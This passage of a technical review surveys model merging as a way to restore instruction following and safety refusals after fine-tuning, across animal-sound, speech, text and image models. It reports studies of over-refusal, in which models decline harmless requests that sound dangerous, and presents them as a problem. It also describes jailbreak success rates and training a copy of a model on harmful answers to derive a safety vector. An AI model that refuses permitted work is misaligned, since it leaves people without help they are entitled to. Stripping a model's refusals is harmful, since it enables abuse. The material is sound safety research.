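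NatureLM-audio's F1 score on this test was 0.09 out of 1, and the merged model scored 0.28 at w = 0.4. Marincione and colleagues call this a new state of the art, but they tested only the merged and unmerged models on their version of the task. They also do not mention using separate recordings to choose w, so the best score may be slightly too high.

To find out why the score tripled, they reduced the test to its two most common species and sorted the errors. With w between 0.6 and 1, the model rarely mistook one species for the other but often gave an answer not on the list. As w fell further, these invalid answers disappeared. Results were best at about w = 0.4. Below that, the model confused the two species or failed to answer slightly more often.

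Marincione and colleagues conclude that the encoder already captures the differences between unfamiliar species, and that the problem is the language model's failure to follow the prompt. In their account, moving the weights toward the text model makes the language model choose from the list, so its answer can reflect what the encoder captures, but adds no knowledge about sounds.

The error pattern fits this explanation, but the two species, the spotted elachura (a small songbird) and Dall's porpoise, were easy to tell apart. A model can do this without capturing finer differences, such as those between two songbirds. The score of 0.28 on the full list is still low, which suggests that following the prompt is not the only difficulty.

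The text model's knowledge of animals may also have contributed. Llama's training text covered many species that were absent from the sound training, so a model closer to Llama might better connect an unfamiliar name with a kind of sound. Earth Species Project's *Prompting Guide*, written for a later version of the model, reports that lowering w to between 0.6 and 0.7 also substantially improves guesses about where a recording was made. The guide attributes this to the text model's knowledge of where species live.

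Restricting the unmerged model's output to names on the list, with rules like SpeechCombine's format forcing, could separate the two explanations. If the unmerged model then scored about 0.28, following the list would account for the whole gain. A lower score would mean that merging had also improved the choice between names.

The best w was 0.4 for this test and about 0.7 for the combined prompt. This is probably because choosing a name from a list depends less on the sound training than recalling two names unaided, so the model can lose more of that training and still do it well. Marincione and colleagues recommend values between 0.4 and 0.6 as a general balance, but add that the best choice depends on the task and the data.

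Merging did not help the model learn from examples in the prompt, an ability that would be useful to biologists who have only a few recordings of a rare animal. Marincione and colleagues put one or five labelled recordings of each species into the prompt. The examples did not consistently improve the results at any w and often made them worse. Neither the original text model nor NatureLM-audio had been trained on prompts with several recordings, so merging had no such ability to restore.

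### Merging and wider training data

The Earth Species Project added merging as an option in NatureLM-audio in May 2025. Its *Usage*, the instructions for that version, suggests setting w between 0.4 and 0.6 and warns that merging somewhat reduces performance on bioacoustic tasks. The project has since trained version 1.1, which defaults to w = 1, or no merging. The table summarises the project's advice for the new version.

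| w | Effect on version 1.1 |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Best for classification, with short answers that resemble labels |
| 0.8 | Fuller answers at minimal cost in accuracy |
| 0.7 | Low enough for structured reports, and still without a large drop in accuracy |
| 0.6 | The most conversational answers, with a meaningful drop in species accuracy |
| Below 0.5 | Not recommended, because skill in bioacoustics falls sharply |

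Version 1.1 seems to need merging less often. In *BEANS-Next and ROOTS*, Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues (2026) describe training it on an expanded set of tasks. Their training prompts include some for identifying both the species and the type of call, and others for choosing a species from a list. Earth Species Project reports that rewording a classification prompt now changes accuracy by only one or two percentage points. Without merging, the model picks the right species from a list about 91 percent of the time, compared with about 77 percent when it has to name the species without a list. These tests differ from those Marincione and colleagues used, but the results suggest that more varied training can fix much of what merging was meant to repair.

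Version 1.1 still struggles with unfamiliar formats. At w = 1, it ignores requests to answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read, and users have to lower w to about 0.7 to get it. Merging remains useful for requests the developers did not anticipate.

More training also did not improve performance on every task. Plachouras and colleagues found that version 1.1 identified birds slightly better than version 1.0, but its accuracy on everyday environmental sounds fell from 82.0 to 36.0 percent. On the zebra finch task it scored 50.1 percent, no better than guessing.

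However, training could teach an ability that merging had not provided. Plachouras and colleagues tuned a copy of version 1.1 on artificial examples that required comparing several recordings. They then gave it four labelled giant otter calls and asked which one matched a new recording. Accuracy rose from 20.0 percent, slightly below chance, to 64.5 percent. On a similar test with species absent from training, it rose from 27.0 to 65.0 percent.

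### What carries over to speech

SALMONN, which has the same kind of design, has shown a similar recovery. *Speech-IFEval* (2025), which tests whether speech models still follow instructions, applies the same rescaling to it. Lowering α from 32 to 4 (w = 0.125) reduced the loss of instruction following relative to the original text model from 50.20 to 8.12 percent, but performance on speech tasks also fell. NatureLM-audio loses much of its trained skill at values of w well above 0.125, so the range that works for animal sounds may not suit speech.

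Two differences limit what the animal-sound results can predict about voice assistants. NatureLM-audio answers only in text, so its merged layers never have to produce sound. It also receives its instructions in writing. If merging makes it slightly worse at interpreting sound, it may misidentify the animal, but it can still read the question. An assistant that hears its instructions could misunderstand the request, so a merge that improves instruction following in writing might not improve it in conversation.

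The tasks are also much simpler than spoken dialogue. Naming a species means choosing one label for a recording of up to ten seconds, and a general impression of the sound may be enough. To understand a spoken request, a model has to recover a sequence of words, and mishearing a single "not" can reverse the meaning. It may also have to follow several turns of conversation. Small losses in listening could therefore do more harm in a voice assistant than in these tasks.

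Marincione and colleagues tested instruction following only through questions about recordings. They ran no text-only tests such as IFEval, so it is unclear how much of Llama's ability to follow written requests was lost or how much merging restored. They also did not test harmful requests. The merged model again puts a colon between two names, so it has recovered some control over the format of its answers, but this is weak evidence that it would also refuse harmful requests again.

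## Text models: restoring refusals and instruction following after fine-tuning

Text models provide the clearest evidence that merging can restore refusals, since no equivalent experiment exists for speech models. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), Farn, Su and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on harmless tasks, then interpolated each one with its original weights. In the worst case, a Llama model trained on medical conversations answered 39 percent of one set of harmful requests, up from 1 percent before training. Merging lowered this to 4 percent without reducing the model's new skill. However, the training was light, and the models' inputs and outputs were still text.

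### Three models and four harmless tasks

Farn and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It, whose developers had trained them to decline harmful requests. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each of four tasks.

- Reasoning: 10,000 questions with worked answers. The test was BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.
- Medical advice: 10,000 real conversations between patients and doctors. The score measures how closely the model's replies resemble the doctors'.
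- Code: 10,000 programming exercises. The score is based on whether at least one of ten attempts at a program works.
- Tool use: a smaller set of requests that the model must turn into calls to other software. The score again measures similarity to reference answers.

They used LoRA with rank 8 on all linear layers and repeated each run with three random seeds. They had planned three passes through the data, but the models performed better earlier in training, so they report results after 500 steps, or 200 for tool use. Each step used eight examples, so each model had seen at most 4,000 examples by then.

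They then tried values of w from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that performed best on held-out examples of the task. They did not use safety tests to choose it, so any refusals that returned were a side effect.

The safety tests used the 520 requests in AdvBench and the 330 in HEx-PHI, which covers eleven categories such as malware, fraud and political campaigning. WildGuard, a text model trained to recognise harmful content, evaluated the replies.

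### How much safety returned

Each cell in the table gives the figure before tuning, after tuning and after a linear merge. Task scores are out of 100. The last two columns show attack success rates in percent, where lower is safer.

| Model and task | Task score | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, reasoning | 61.3 / 67.8 / 69.2 | 0.00 / 4.25 / 0.64 | 1.22 / 12.41 / 6.38 |
| Llama, medical | 52.4 / 57.1 / 57.4 | 0.00 / 30.06 / 0.32 | 1.22 / 38.85 / 4.06 |
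| Llama, code | 71.6 / 74.2 / 75.3 | 0.00 / 2.25 / 0.71 | 1.22 / 11.67 / 4.27 |
| Llama, tools | 89.8 / 89.9 / 92.7 | 0.00 / 0.83 / 0.77 | 1.22 / 3.45 / 2.44 |
| Gemma, reasoning | 29.0 / 39.2 / 40.1 | 0.58 / 0.38 / 0.06 | 0.00 / 0.51 / 0.00 |
| Gemma, medical | 51.5 / 52.5 / 52.4 | 0.58 / 1.41 / 1.15 | 0.00 / 1.92 / 1.21 |
| Gemma, code | 52.0 / 52.6 / 53.0 | 0.58 / 2.76 / 1.73 | 0.00 / 5.76 / 3.03 |
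| Gemma, tools | 72.8 / 88.0 / 87.9 | 0.58 / 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.00 / 0.10 / 0.20 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 24.2 / 65.9 / 67.0 | 0.38 / 2.44 / 1.03 | 9.09 / 17.88 / 12.32 |
| Qwen, medical | 52.7 / 57.5 / 57.2 | 0.38 / 0.77 / 0.45 | 9.09 / 12.42 / 11.11 |
| Qwen, code | 85.9 / 88.1 / 89.4 | 0.38 / 0.64 / 0.32 | 9.09 / 7.98 / 7.88 |
| Qwen, tools | 93.6 / 93.7 / 94.9 | 0.38 / 0.58 / 0.13 | 9.09 / 8.08 / 9.39 |

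Merging lowered the AdvBench rate in eleven of the twelve cases and left it unchanged in the other. It lowered the HEx-PHI rate in ten. Many of these changes are tiny because Gemma and Qwen lost little safety during fine-tuning. The evidence for a large recovery comes mostly from Llama.

Even there, the recovery was incomplete. On HEx-PHI, the merge removed 92 percent of the increase in harmful requests answered after medical training, 71 percent of the increase after code training and about half of the increase after each of the other two. The merged Llama models still answered two to five times as many of these requests as the original model.

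Merging raised the HEx-PHI rate in two cases, both on tool use. Tuning had made Qwen slightly safer than the original on this test, so moving its weights back towards the original's removed the improvement. Interpolation brings a model closer to its original behaviour, even when that behaviour was worse.

The merged models also outscored the tuned ones on nine of the twelve tasks. This fits the earlier finding that training often moves weights past the best balance between new and old ability. Part of the new skill may also have been easy to keep after merging. Qwen's reasoning score rose from 24 to 66 after training on at most 4,000 examples, probably more because it learned the expected answer format than because it learned to reason.

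Farn and colleagues compared merging with two standard ways of restraining training, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network) and weight decay (which shrinks the weights). Neither was reliable. On the reasoning task, Llama's HEx-PHI rate was 36.0 percent with dropout and 30.7 percent with weight decay, compared with 12.4 percent for ordinary tuning.

Tuning also increased harmful replies on subjects unrelated to the task. The original Llama gave harmful replies in only three HEx-PHI categories (malware, political campaigning and privacy violations). After training on reasoning or medical advice, it gave them in all eleven. Merging reduced the number of harmful replies in most categories but had no effect in some.

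Merging helped at every model size. The amount of safety lost in fine-tuning did not consistently rise or fall with size. Among Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the smaller ones lost more, but the 9-billion-weight Gemma lost more than the 2-billion-weight one.

### SLERP, DARE and instruction following

Farn and colleagues repeated the experiment with DARE and with SLERP, short for "spherical linear interpolation". SLERP treats the two sets of weights as arrows from a common point and moves along the arc between them instead of the straight line. If the angle between the arrows is Ω, then

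merged = [sin((1 − w)·Ω)·θ₀ + sin(w·Ω)·θ₁] / sin Ω

The sine of a small angle is almost equal to the angle, so for small angles the formula reduces to ordinary interpolation. Light tuning barely changes the direction of the weights, so the two methods should give nearly the same model at the same w. DARE should too, because it preserves the average change.

In eleven of the twelve cases, linear merging, DARE and SLERP gave HEx-PHI rates within about 1.3 points of each other. The exception was Llama after medical training, where the rate was 4.1 percent with linear merging, 23.4 percent with DARE and 24.3 percent with SLERP.

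A likely explanation is that Farn and colleagues selected a larger w for DARE and SLERP in that case. They do not report the values, but the medical scores of these two merges, 57.6 and 57.9, are slightly above the linear merge's 57.4. If so, they gained half a point on the task by choosing a model that answered six times as many harmful requests. Developers who choose w by task score alone could make the same mistake, and testing refusals at each w would reveal it.

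Farn and colleagues also tested the Llama models on IFEval. Fine-tuning lowered both prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy, with the largest drops after tuning on the reasoning and medical tasks. Merging brought both measures close to their original levels, though Farn and colleagues show this only in a chart.

### RESTA and Safe LoRA

Other repairs use a *safety vector*, which is the change in a model's weights as it becomes safer. Developers can compute one by subtracting an unsafe model's weights from a safe model's. *LSSF* (2026), a later method of this kind, creates the unsafe model by training the safe one on a small set of harmful requests with compliant answers, since removing safety is much easier than adding it.

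RESTA, which Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts this harmful change from a tuned model:

repaired = θ_tuned − α·(θ_harmful − θ_original)

Suppose a weight was 0.40 in the original model. Task tuning moved it to 0.46, while training the original model on harmful answers moved it to 0.30, a change of −0.10. With α = 0.5, RESTA subtracts half of that harmful change from the task-tuned weight, giving 0.46 + 0.05 = 0.51. Interpolating between the original and task-tuned weights at w = 0.5 would give 0.43. RESTA moves the weight away from the harmful model even if this takes it further from the original. It can damage task skill if the harmful change overlaps with useful ones.

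Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues also introduced in 2024, changes the LoRA update itself. For each layer it computes

V = W_instruct − W_base

which is that layer's part of the instruction vector. It then builds the matrix

C = V·Vᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Multiplying an update by C keeps mainly the part that lies in the directions instruction tuning changed most. Safe LoRA makes this replacement only in layers where the update and its projected version point in sufficiently different directions.

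Plain interpolation requires only the models from before and after fine-tuning. Safe LoRA requires the weights of both the base model and the instruction-tuned model, and RESTA requires harmful training data and an extra training run.

### How SafeMERGE chooses layers

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) combine Safe LoRA's test with a merge in a five-step method. They assume that fine-tuning damages safety in only some layers, so a repair should change only those.

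1. Tune an instruction-tuned model on the task with LoRA. Call a layer's update ΔW_task.
2. Train a second copy on harmful requests paired with safe replies. Call its update ΔW_safe. Djuhera and colleagues tried between 100 and 2,500 examples from a public collection and kept the safest resulting model. The same safe model can serve for any number of tasks.
3. Compute V and C for each layer, as in Safe LoRA.
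4. Measure the cosine similarity between ΔW_task and C·ΔW_task. This is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If it is below a threshold, usually about 0.7, treat the layer as unsafe.
5. Merge each unsafe layer with the same layer of the safe model, and leave the others as they are.

With w as the share given to the task-tuned model, the merged layer is

W = W_original + w·ΔW_task + (1 − w)·ΔW_safe

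Djuhera and colleagues mostly used w between 0.7 and 0.8. At those values, SafeMERGE reduces the task change by 20 to 30 percent in the layers it selects and adds 20 to 30 percent of the change from a separate round of safety training. Leaving out the safety-training change gives plain interpolation with the original model.

The similarity score in step 4 cannot distinguish an update that reinforces instruction tuning from one that exactly reverses it, because V appears twice in C and its sign cancels out. The test can still find layers where fine-tuning mostly moved the weights in unrelated directions. Djuhera and colleagues describe a low score as covering both unrelated and opposing updates, but that does not follow from the formula.

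Choosing layers by direction still worked much better than choosing those that had changed most. On a Llama 3.1 model tuned on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, choosing the most changed layers cut accuracy from 78.2 to 42.1 percent, whereas choosing by direction left it at 78.5. With their preferred thresholds, Djuhera and colleagues merged 28 of the 64 adapted matrices in Llama 2, 29 of 64 in Llama 3.1 and 34 of 56 in the two Qwen models.

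### Results on four models

Djuhera and colleagues compared SafeMERGE with four alternatives, including the plain merging with the original model that Farn and colleagues proposed. Another, SafeInstruct, mixes 2,500 safety examples into the task training, much like replay. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on GSM8K, then the attack success rate on DirectHarm, another set of harmful requests.

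| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.7 / 5.0 | 73.8 / 11.3 | 58.4 / 18.2 | 54.6 / 14.2 |
| Tuned on GSM8K | 27.4 / 27.8 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 77.0 / 22.1 |
| SafeInstruct | 26.0 / 7.5 | 77.4 / 12.5 | 72.7 / 13.7 | 77.8 / 12.5 |
| RESTA | 24.9 / 7.5 | 74.2 / 11.9 | 60.7 / 18.8 | 56.3 / 18.3 |
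| Merge with original | 25.9 / 9.5 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 69.3 / 17.4 | 65.7 / 17.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 26.2 / 10.2 | 77.9 / 15.1 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 78.1 / 19.4 |
| SafeMERGE | 27.0 / 7.5 | 78.5 / 8.8 | 72.9 / 8.2 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

SafeMERGE had the lowest attack success rate on all four models, tied with SafeInstruct and RESTA on Llama 2, and kept almost all of the skill gained in fine-tuning. Results were similar for models tuned on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, where SafeMERGE lowered the DirectHarm rate from 12.5–26.0 percent to 8.1–11.1 percent. It also did well on three telecommunications datasets. Within SafeMERGE, DARE gave almost the same results as linear merging, while TIES usually undid much of the task training.

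On three of the four models, SafeMERGE made the tuned model safer than the original. The extra safety training is a natural explanation, since plain interpolation draws its safety only from the original model and has no obvious way to surpass it. The contribution of layer selection is less clear, because Djuhera and colleagues do not report a version that merges the selected layers with the original weights. That version would need no safe model, and it would separate the effect of choosing layers from the effect of adding safety training.

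The results also support Farn and colleagues' main finding. Plain merging removed at least 80 percent of the increase in harmful answers in both Llama models and about 56 percent in Qwen2.5. It made Qwen2 slightly safer than the original.

Djuhera and colleagues found a larger loss of task skill than Farn and colleagues did, about 1 point on three models and 11 on Qwen2.5. This may be because Farn and colleagues picked the best w for each task, while Djuhera and colleagues used a factor of 0.5 throughout. Their formula adds half of the original weights to the full tuned weights, which would enlarge every weight by about half, so they presumably computed an average instead.

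IFEval scores fell by less than a point after tuning in these experiments, so there was almost nothing for any method to recover.

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) compared several repairs on the same damaged model. They tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, which lowered its refusal rate on the harmful requests in HarmBench from 87.0 to 57.5 percent. SafeMERGE raised the rate to 72.0 percent, recovering about half of the loss, and kept the model's medical accuracy. RESTA raised it to only 60.0 percent, lowered medical accuracy by 4 points, and lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench from 81.5 to 76.5 percent.

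They also tried adding a safety vector directly to the tuned weights. Adding it at a fifth of its strength also raised refusals on HarmBench to 72.0 percent. At full strength, refusals fell to 13.5 percent and medical accuracy to 20.7 percent. These results show that recovery can be partial and that too strong a repair can worsen both safety and task skill, although Song and Zheng describe safety losses from tuning as reversible through merging.

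### A clinical model that gained instruction following

In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) merged two models derived from the Llama 3.1 base model. One was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The other, GatorTronLlama, was the base model after continued pre-training on 282 billion tokens of medical literature, guidelines and hospital notes.

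With w as the clinical model's share, the merge is

merged = w·θ_clinical + (1 − w)·θ_instruct

Subtracting the base model's weights from each parent gives an equivalent form:

merged = θ_base + w·τ_clinical + (1 − w)·τ_inst

This method closely resembles SpeechCombine, except that SpeechCombine keeps the instruction vector at full strength. Here, increasing one vector's weight reduces the other's.

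The clinical model scored 22.4 percent on IFEval, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 52.5. A SLERP merge with w = 0.3 scored 51.7. Its average on medical questions was 69.7 percent, slightly above the clinical model's 69.0 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 68.5. With w = 0.6, the medical average reached 70.4 percent. Making nine merged models took 40 minutes on one GPU, compared with more than 18 hours for instruction-tuning the clinical model.

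The clinical model started from a base model and never had instruction training, so the merge gave it a new ability rather than restoring a lost one. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless present the merge as a cure for catastrophic forgetting. The medical tests also provide little evidence about whether specialist knowledge survived, because the two parent models' scores differed by only half a point.

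The better evidence comes from five clinical writing tasks, such as summarising X-ray reports. Lyu and colleagues tuned the models on each task, and the SLERP merge scored highest on all five. The linear merge scored below the unmerged clinical model on two of them, turning conversations into notes and listing a patient's active problems.

The experiment shows that merging can work after very long training, which is encouraging for speech models. But the clinical training used only written text and did not change the kinds of input and output the model handles. Lyu and colleagues did not test refusals, and they leave clinical safety to future work.

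### Averaging during training

Verma and colleagues found with their shopping model that when training is aggressive, merging at the end can be too late to restore lost abilities. Their method, ORBIT, averages weights during training instead. It measures distance from the original model as the share of weights that have changed sign, and averages when that share reaches about 0.7 percent.

Ordinary training on sports products lowered the model's average over eight written tests from 35.7 to 15.5 percent. With ORBIT and a limit of 0.75 percent, the average was 29.0 percent, but the recommendations were less accurate. The correct product appeared among the model's top ten suggestions 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent after ordinary training. A larger model, with 4 billion weights, averaged 47.9 percent on the written tests, down from 57.0 percent originally.

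Averaging repeatedly may matter more than measuring the distance. Averaging the larger model's weights every 2,000 steps, regardless of the distance, gave 48.1 percent on the written tests and almost the same accuracy on recommendations.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from averaging. Verma and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.02 for ordinary training but a constant 0.001 for the runs with averaging. They report no run that used the lower rate without averaging, so some of the improvement could come from the lower rate itself. They did not test refusals or LoRA.

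### Objections to merging as a safety repair

Most of the safety results depend on automatic judges. Farn and colleagues acknowledge that WildGuard can misjudge subtle requests, and that its harmful-or-safe labels don't show how severe a harm is or whether a refusal was appropriate, but add that it performs about as well as GPT-4 on several tests of this kind. Djuhera and colleagues checked their main judge, Llama Guard, against a second classifier and found similar rates and much the same ranking of methods. This agreement makes an error peculiar to one judge less likely, but both could miss the same subtle harms.

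The choice of test can matter even more. Seth and colleagues tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama on medical text and found that it refused 79.5 percent of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1 percent of those in AdvBench. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. They used a trained judge for HarmBench, but for AdvBench they looked for standard refusal phrases at the start of each reply, so a reply that gave no harmful help but began differently would not count as a refusal.

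Another objection is that the main experiments used only direct requests. Many people who want harmful answers disguise their requests or use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's training. Farn and colleagues, like Djuhera and colleagues, reply that they meant to study what models forget during harmless training, and that resistance to attack is a different problem requiring different tests. This is a fair defence of their claims, but it leaves developers without evidence that a merged model would resist a determined user.

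Seth and colleagues repaired fine-tuned models by adding a safety vector and averaged their refusal rates over seven safety tests, one of which used adversarial prompts. Tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama on legal text had lowered the average from 80.3 to 51.9 percent, and the repair raised it to 72.8 percent. Tuning a 3-billion-weight Llama on code had lowered it from 78.1 to 13.6 percent, and the repair raised it to 68.0 percent. So this kind of repair still helps when the tests include some attacks, but the averages don't show how well it works against attacks alone.

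A low attack success rate could also mean that a model refuses too much. Neither Farn and colleagues nor Djuhera and colleagues report how often their merged models decline harmless requests that sound dangerous. The high task scores show that the models don't refuse everything, but they could still be too cautious about, for example, questions on medicines.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) measured unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals separately in publicly shared models. Models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct were on average less safe than that model, but refused slightly fewer harmless requests. Those related to a small Qwen model showed no average loss of safety, but refused more harmless requests. Interpolation should reduce both problems because it moves a model toward its original behaviour. Methods that add extra safety training or a safety vector could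 make unnecessary refusals more common.

The last objection is that a merged model can inherit faults from the models it combines, as Farn and colleagues acknowledge. In their results, the original Qwen answered 9.1 percent of the harmful HEx-PHI requests, so returning to it completely would still leave that many harmful answers. Djuhera and colleagues add that some instruction-tuned models, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, are not safety-aligned to begin with. Their solution is to merge with a model that has had extra safety training, which requires preparing such a model.

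Merging toward a base model carries a greater risk. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that averaging instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with their base versions lowered their scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, to around the base models' level, while their knowledge of hazardous subjects barely changed. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. This argument may reassure regulators somewhat, but it is much less reassuring for a company whose customers would use the merged model.

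Restoring safety by interpolation requires a safe model from before the tuning. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) explains that Safe LoRA works poorly on reasoning models such as the R1-distilled series because they did not start from aligned models. A speech model trained from a base model has the same problem, so developers would have to add refusals from elsewhere, for example with an instruction vector.

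## Image models: merging after a text model learns to see

A model that answers questions about pictures is usually built like a speech model that listens but does not speak, with an image encoder in place of the speech encoder. Merging such a model partway back to its original text model tends to restore most of the lost text ability, often with little loss of image skill. The evidence on refusals is less direct. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) restored refusals by merging with an image model that had extra safety training, rather than with the original text model.

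### Image training removed refusals but not knowledge

Lee and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, an instruction-tuned model with safety training, and followed the recipe of LLaVA, a widely copied image model. They trained the adapter alone, then trained the adapter and the whole text model in a single pass through LLaVA's image instructions. This took about six hours on four GPUs. Before training, they removed every example that automatic classifiers flagged as unsafe, to rule out harmful examples as the cause of any damage.

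The attack success rate on harmful written requests still rose from 10.4 to 54.4 percent, and the rate on harmful requests that involved images was 96.2 percent. The model's average score on seven written tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages was 51.4 percent both before and after image training, so a developer who tested only these abilities would have missed the rise in successful attacks.

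The original model was also far too cautious. It refused 68.0 percent of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After image training, it refused 19.6 percent. Fully restoring the original weights would presumably bring the caution back.

Earlier research had linked refusals to layers 6 to 14 of the text model. Freezing those layers during image training lowered the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the model answered) from 58.6 to 41.3 percent for written requests, but only from 97.3 to 91.5 percent for requests with images. Freezing the layers before or after them did not help. This is the closest the experiments come to testing what the original weights can do for safety. However, the comparison may mix two models, because the starting figures differ from the main results for Llama and nearly match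 those for Vicuna.

### Merging a safe image model with a talkative one

For the merge, Lee and colleagues trained two copies of the finished image model further. One learned from VLGuard, a collection of image-based safety examples, and the other from about 46,000 conversations about images. They averaged the two copies, with a share of 0.4 for the safety-tuned one. Since both copies started from the same image model, the result is

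merged = θ_image + 0.4·τ_safety + 0.6·τ_chat

This formula adds 40 percent of the weight change from a round of safety training, much as SafeMERGE does in text models. It does not move the weights toward the original text model.

The table compares the merge with two kinds of safety fine-tuning. Each cell gives the percentage for Llama 2 Chat, then for Vicuna. The first two result columns are attack success rates. The image score is the average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures.

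| Model | Harmful written requests | Harmful image requests | Harmless requests refused | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text model | 10.4 / 11.6 | – | 68.0 / 27.3 | – |
| Image model | 54.4 / 58.7 | 96.2 / 97.3 | 19.6 / 25.3 | 64.3 / 61.1 |
| Safety examples mixed into image training | 44.8 / 51.1 | 3.1 / 8.0 | 21.2 / 27.8 | 64.1 / 60.9 |
| Safety training afterwards | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 1.1 | 73.2 / 92.8 | 42.3 / 39.9 |
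| Merge | 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.7 / 1.1 | – / 31.1 | 61.6 / 49.4 |

Mixing in safety examples made the model refuse harmful image requests but had little effect on harmful written ones. Safety training afterwards made the model refuse both, but it then also refused most of the harmless questions in XSTest. The merge kept attack success rates low. With Vicuna, it also cut unnecessary refusals from 92.8 to 31.1 percent, close to the original text model's rate. Apparently 40 percent of the weight change from safety training is enough to make the model refuse harmful requests, and the rest of the change causes most of the unnecessary refusals.

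The gain in image score is probably smaller than it looks. Almost all of the Llama model's drop after safety training came from one test, MME, where accuracy fell from 61.2 to 2.0 percent. Each MME question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent. A score of 2 percent means the model mostly gave neither answer, perhaps because it refused, and the merge may only have made it answer again. With Vicuna, the merge recovered less than half of the lost image score.

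Lee and colleagues also chose the 0.4 share using the same tests they report results on, so the scores may be slightly too high. They do not report a merge of the safety-tuned copy with the plain image model, which would show whether the chat-tuned copy contributed anything.

### Two different safety problems

Later research offers another explanation for unsafe answers to images. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues found that adding an image shifts the model's internal representation of a request away from those of the text-only inputs the model was optimised for. They corrected this shift while the model was answering, without changing any weights. This reduced the share of unsafe answers to image inputs from a 7-billion-weight LLaVA model from 61.5 percent to as little as 3.2 percent. *VLM-Guard* (2025) likewise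 attributes unsafe answers to a gap between image and text representations, which blurs the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

This account fits Lee and colleagues' results on images but not their results on text. The attack success rate on text requests rose fivefold, even though these requests have no image to shift their representation. That part of the loss must come from the changed weights, so merging with the original text model could plausibly reverse it. Merging may help much less with requests contained in images, because the original model never learned to refuse them.

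*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) gives a reason to check merged models for excessive refusals. It combines a language model tuned to refuse jailbreaks with one tuned to classify requests by how safe they are. Across four merging methods, the merged models still refused 81 to 85 percent of jailbreaks, but their classification accuracy was at most 12.9 percent. The refusal training had changed the weights more in every layer, so it dominated the merge. Lee and colleagues' merged Vicuna model did not refuse so indiscriminately, but they give no XSTest result after merging for Llama, their main model.

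### A small step back toward the text model

The studies of text ability do merge the image model with the original text model. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* tested this on LLaVA models built on Mistral and Vicuna, using a version of TIES that moves only the weights that changed most. The table shows the results for Mistral, in percent, with the paper's merging factor converted to w. The second column averages eight written tests, including the mathematics test GSM8K, and the last three show results on tests of image understanding.

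| w | Written average | GSM8K | GQA | MMBench | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (image model) | 56.0 | 32.8 | 55.1 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| 0.95 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 62.7 | 66.3 | 63.9 |
| 0.9 | 59.3 | 43.1 | 59.8 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| 0.5 | 58.8 | 40.8 | 14.1 | 46.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.1 | 58.6 | 38.9 | 0.0 | 37.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 (text model) | 58.5 | 39.5 | – | – | – |

At w = 0.9, the merged model's average on the written tests was slightly higher than the original text model's. Its scores rose on the three image tests in the table but fell on two others. So this 10 percent step toward the text model recovered the whole average loss on the written tests, whereas a step of similar size in the Llama speech experiment recovered almost nothing. But the image model had lost only 2.5 points, while the speech model had lost more than 50.

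Some image scores change too abruptly to reflect what the model can see. A 5 percent step raised the MMBench score by almost 26 points, which suggests that the unmerged model often answered in a form that the scoring rejected. The near-zero scores at w = 0.1 could have a similar cause, since a model close to the original Mistral might write full sentences where the test expects a word or two. As in the animal-sound experiments, the scores measure both perception and the ability to answer in the required form.

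The Vicuna versions had little text ability to recover, since they matched or beat the original model on most written tests, with GSM8K the main exception. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, every image model outperformed its text model. The researchers examined 60 questions that only the image models answered correctly, and judged that pictures could have supplied the knowledge needed for 60 percent of them. Merging can lose such gains. The Mistral model's score on this test rose from 72.2 to 74.0 percent at w = 0.9 but fell to 68.5 percent at w = 0.5.

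### Aya Vision gives most of the weight to the text model

The company Cohere took a much larger step with its own image models. In *Aya Vision*, Dash, Nan and colleagues (2025) started from text models that already had instruction and preference training in 23 languages. They trained the adapter first, then the adapter and text model together on about 10 million examples. Finally, they interpolated between the tuned and original text models and kept the trained encoder and adapter. Cohere Labs' *Tiny Aya Vision* gives w as 0.4 for the version with 8 billion weights, so the original text model had the larger share.

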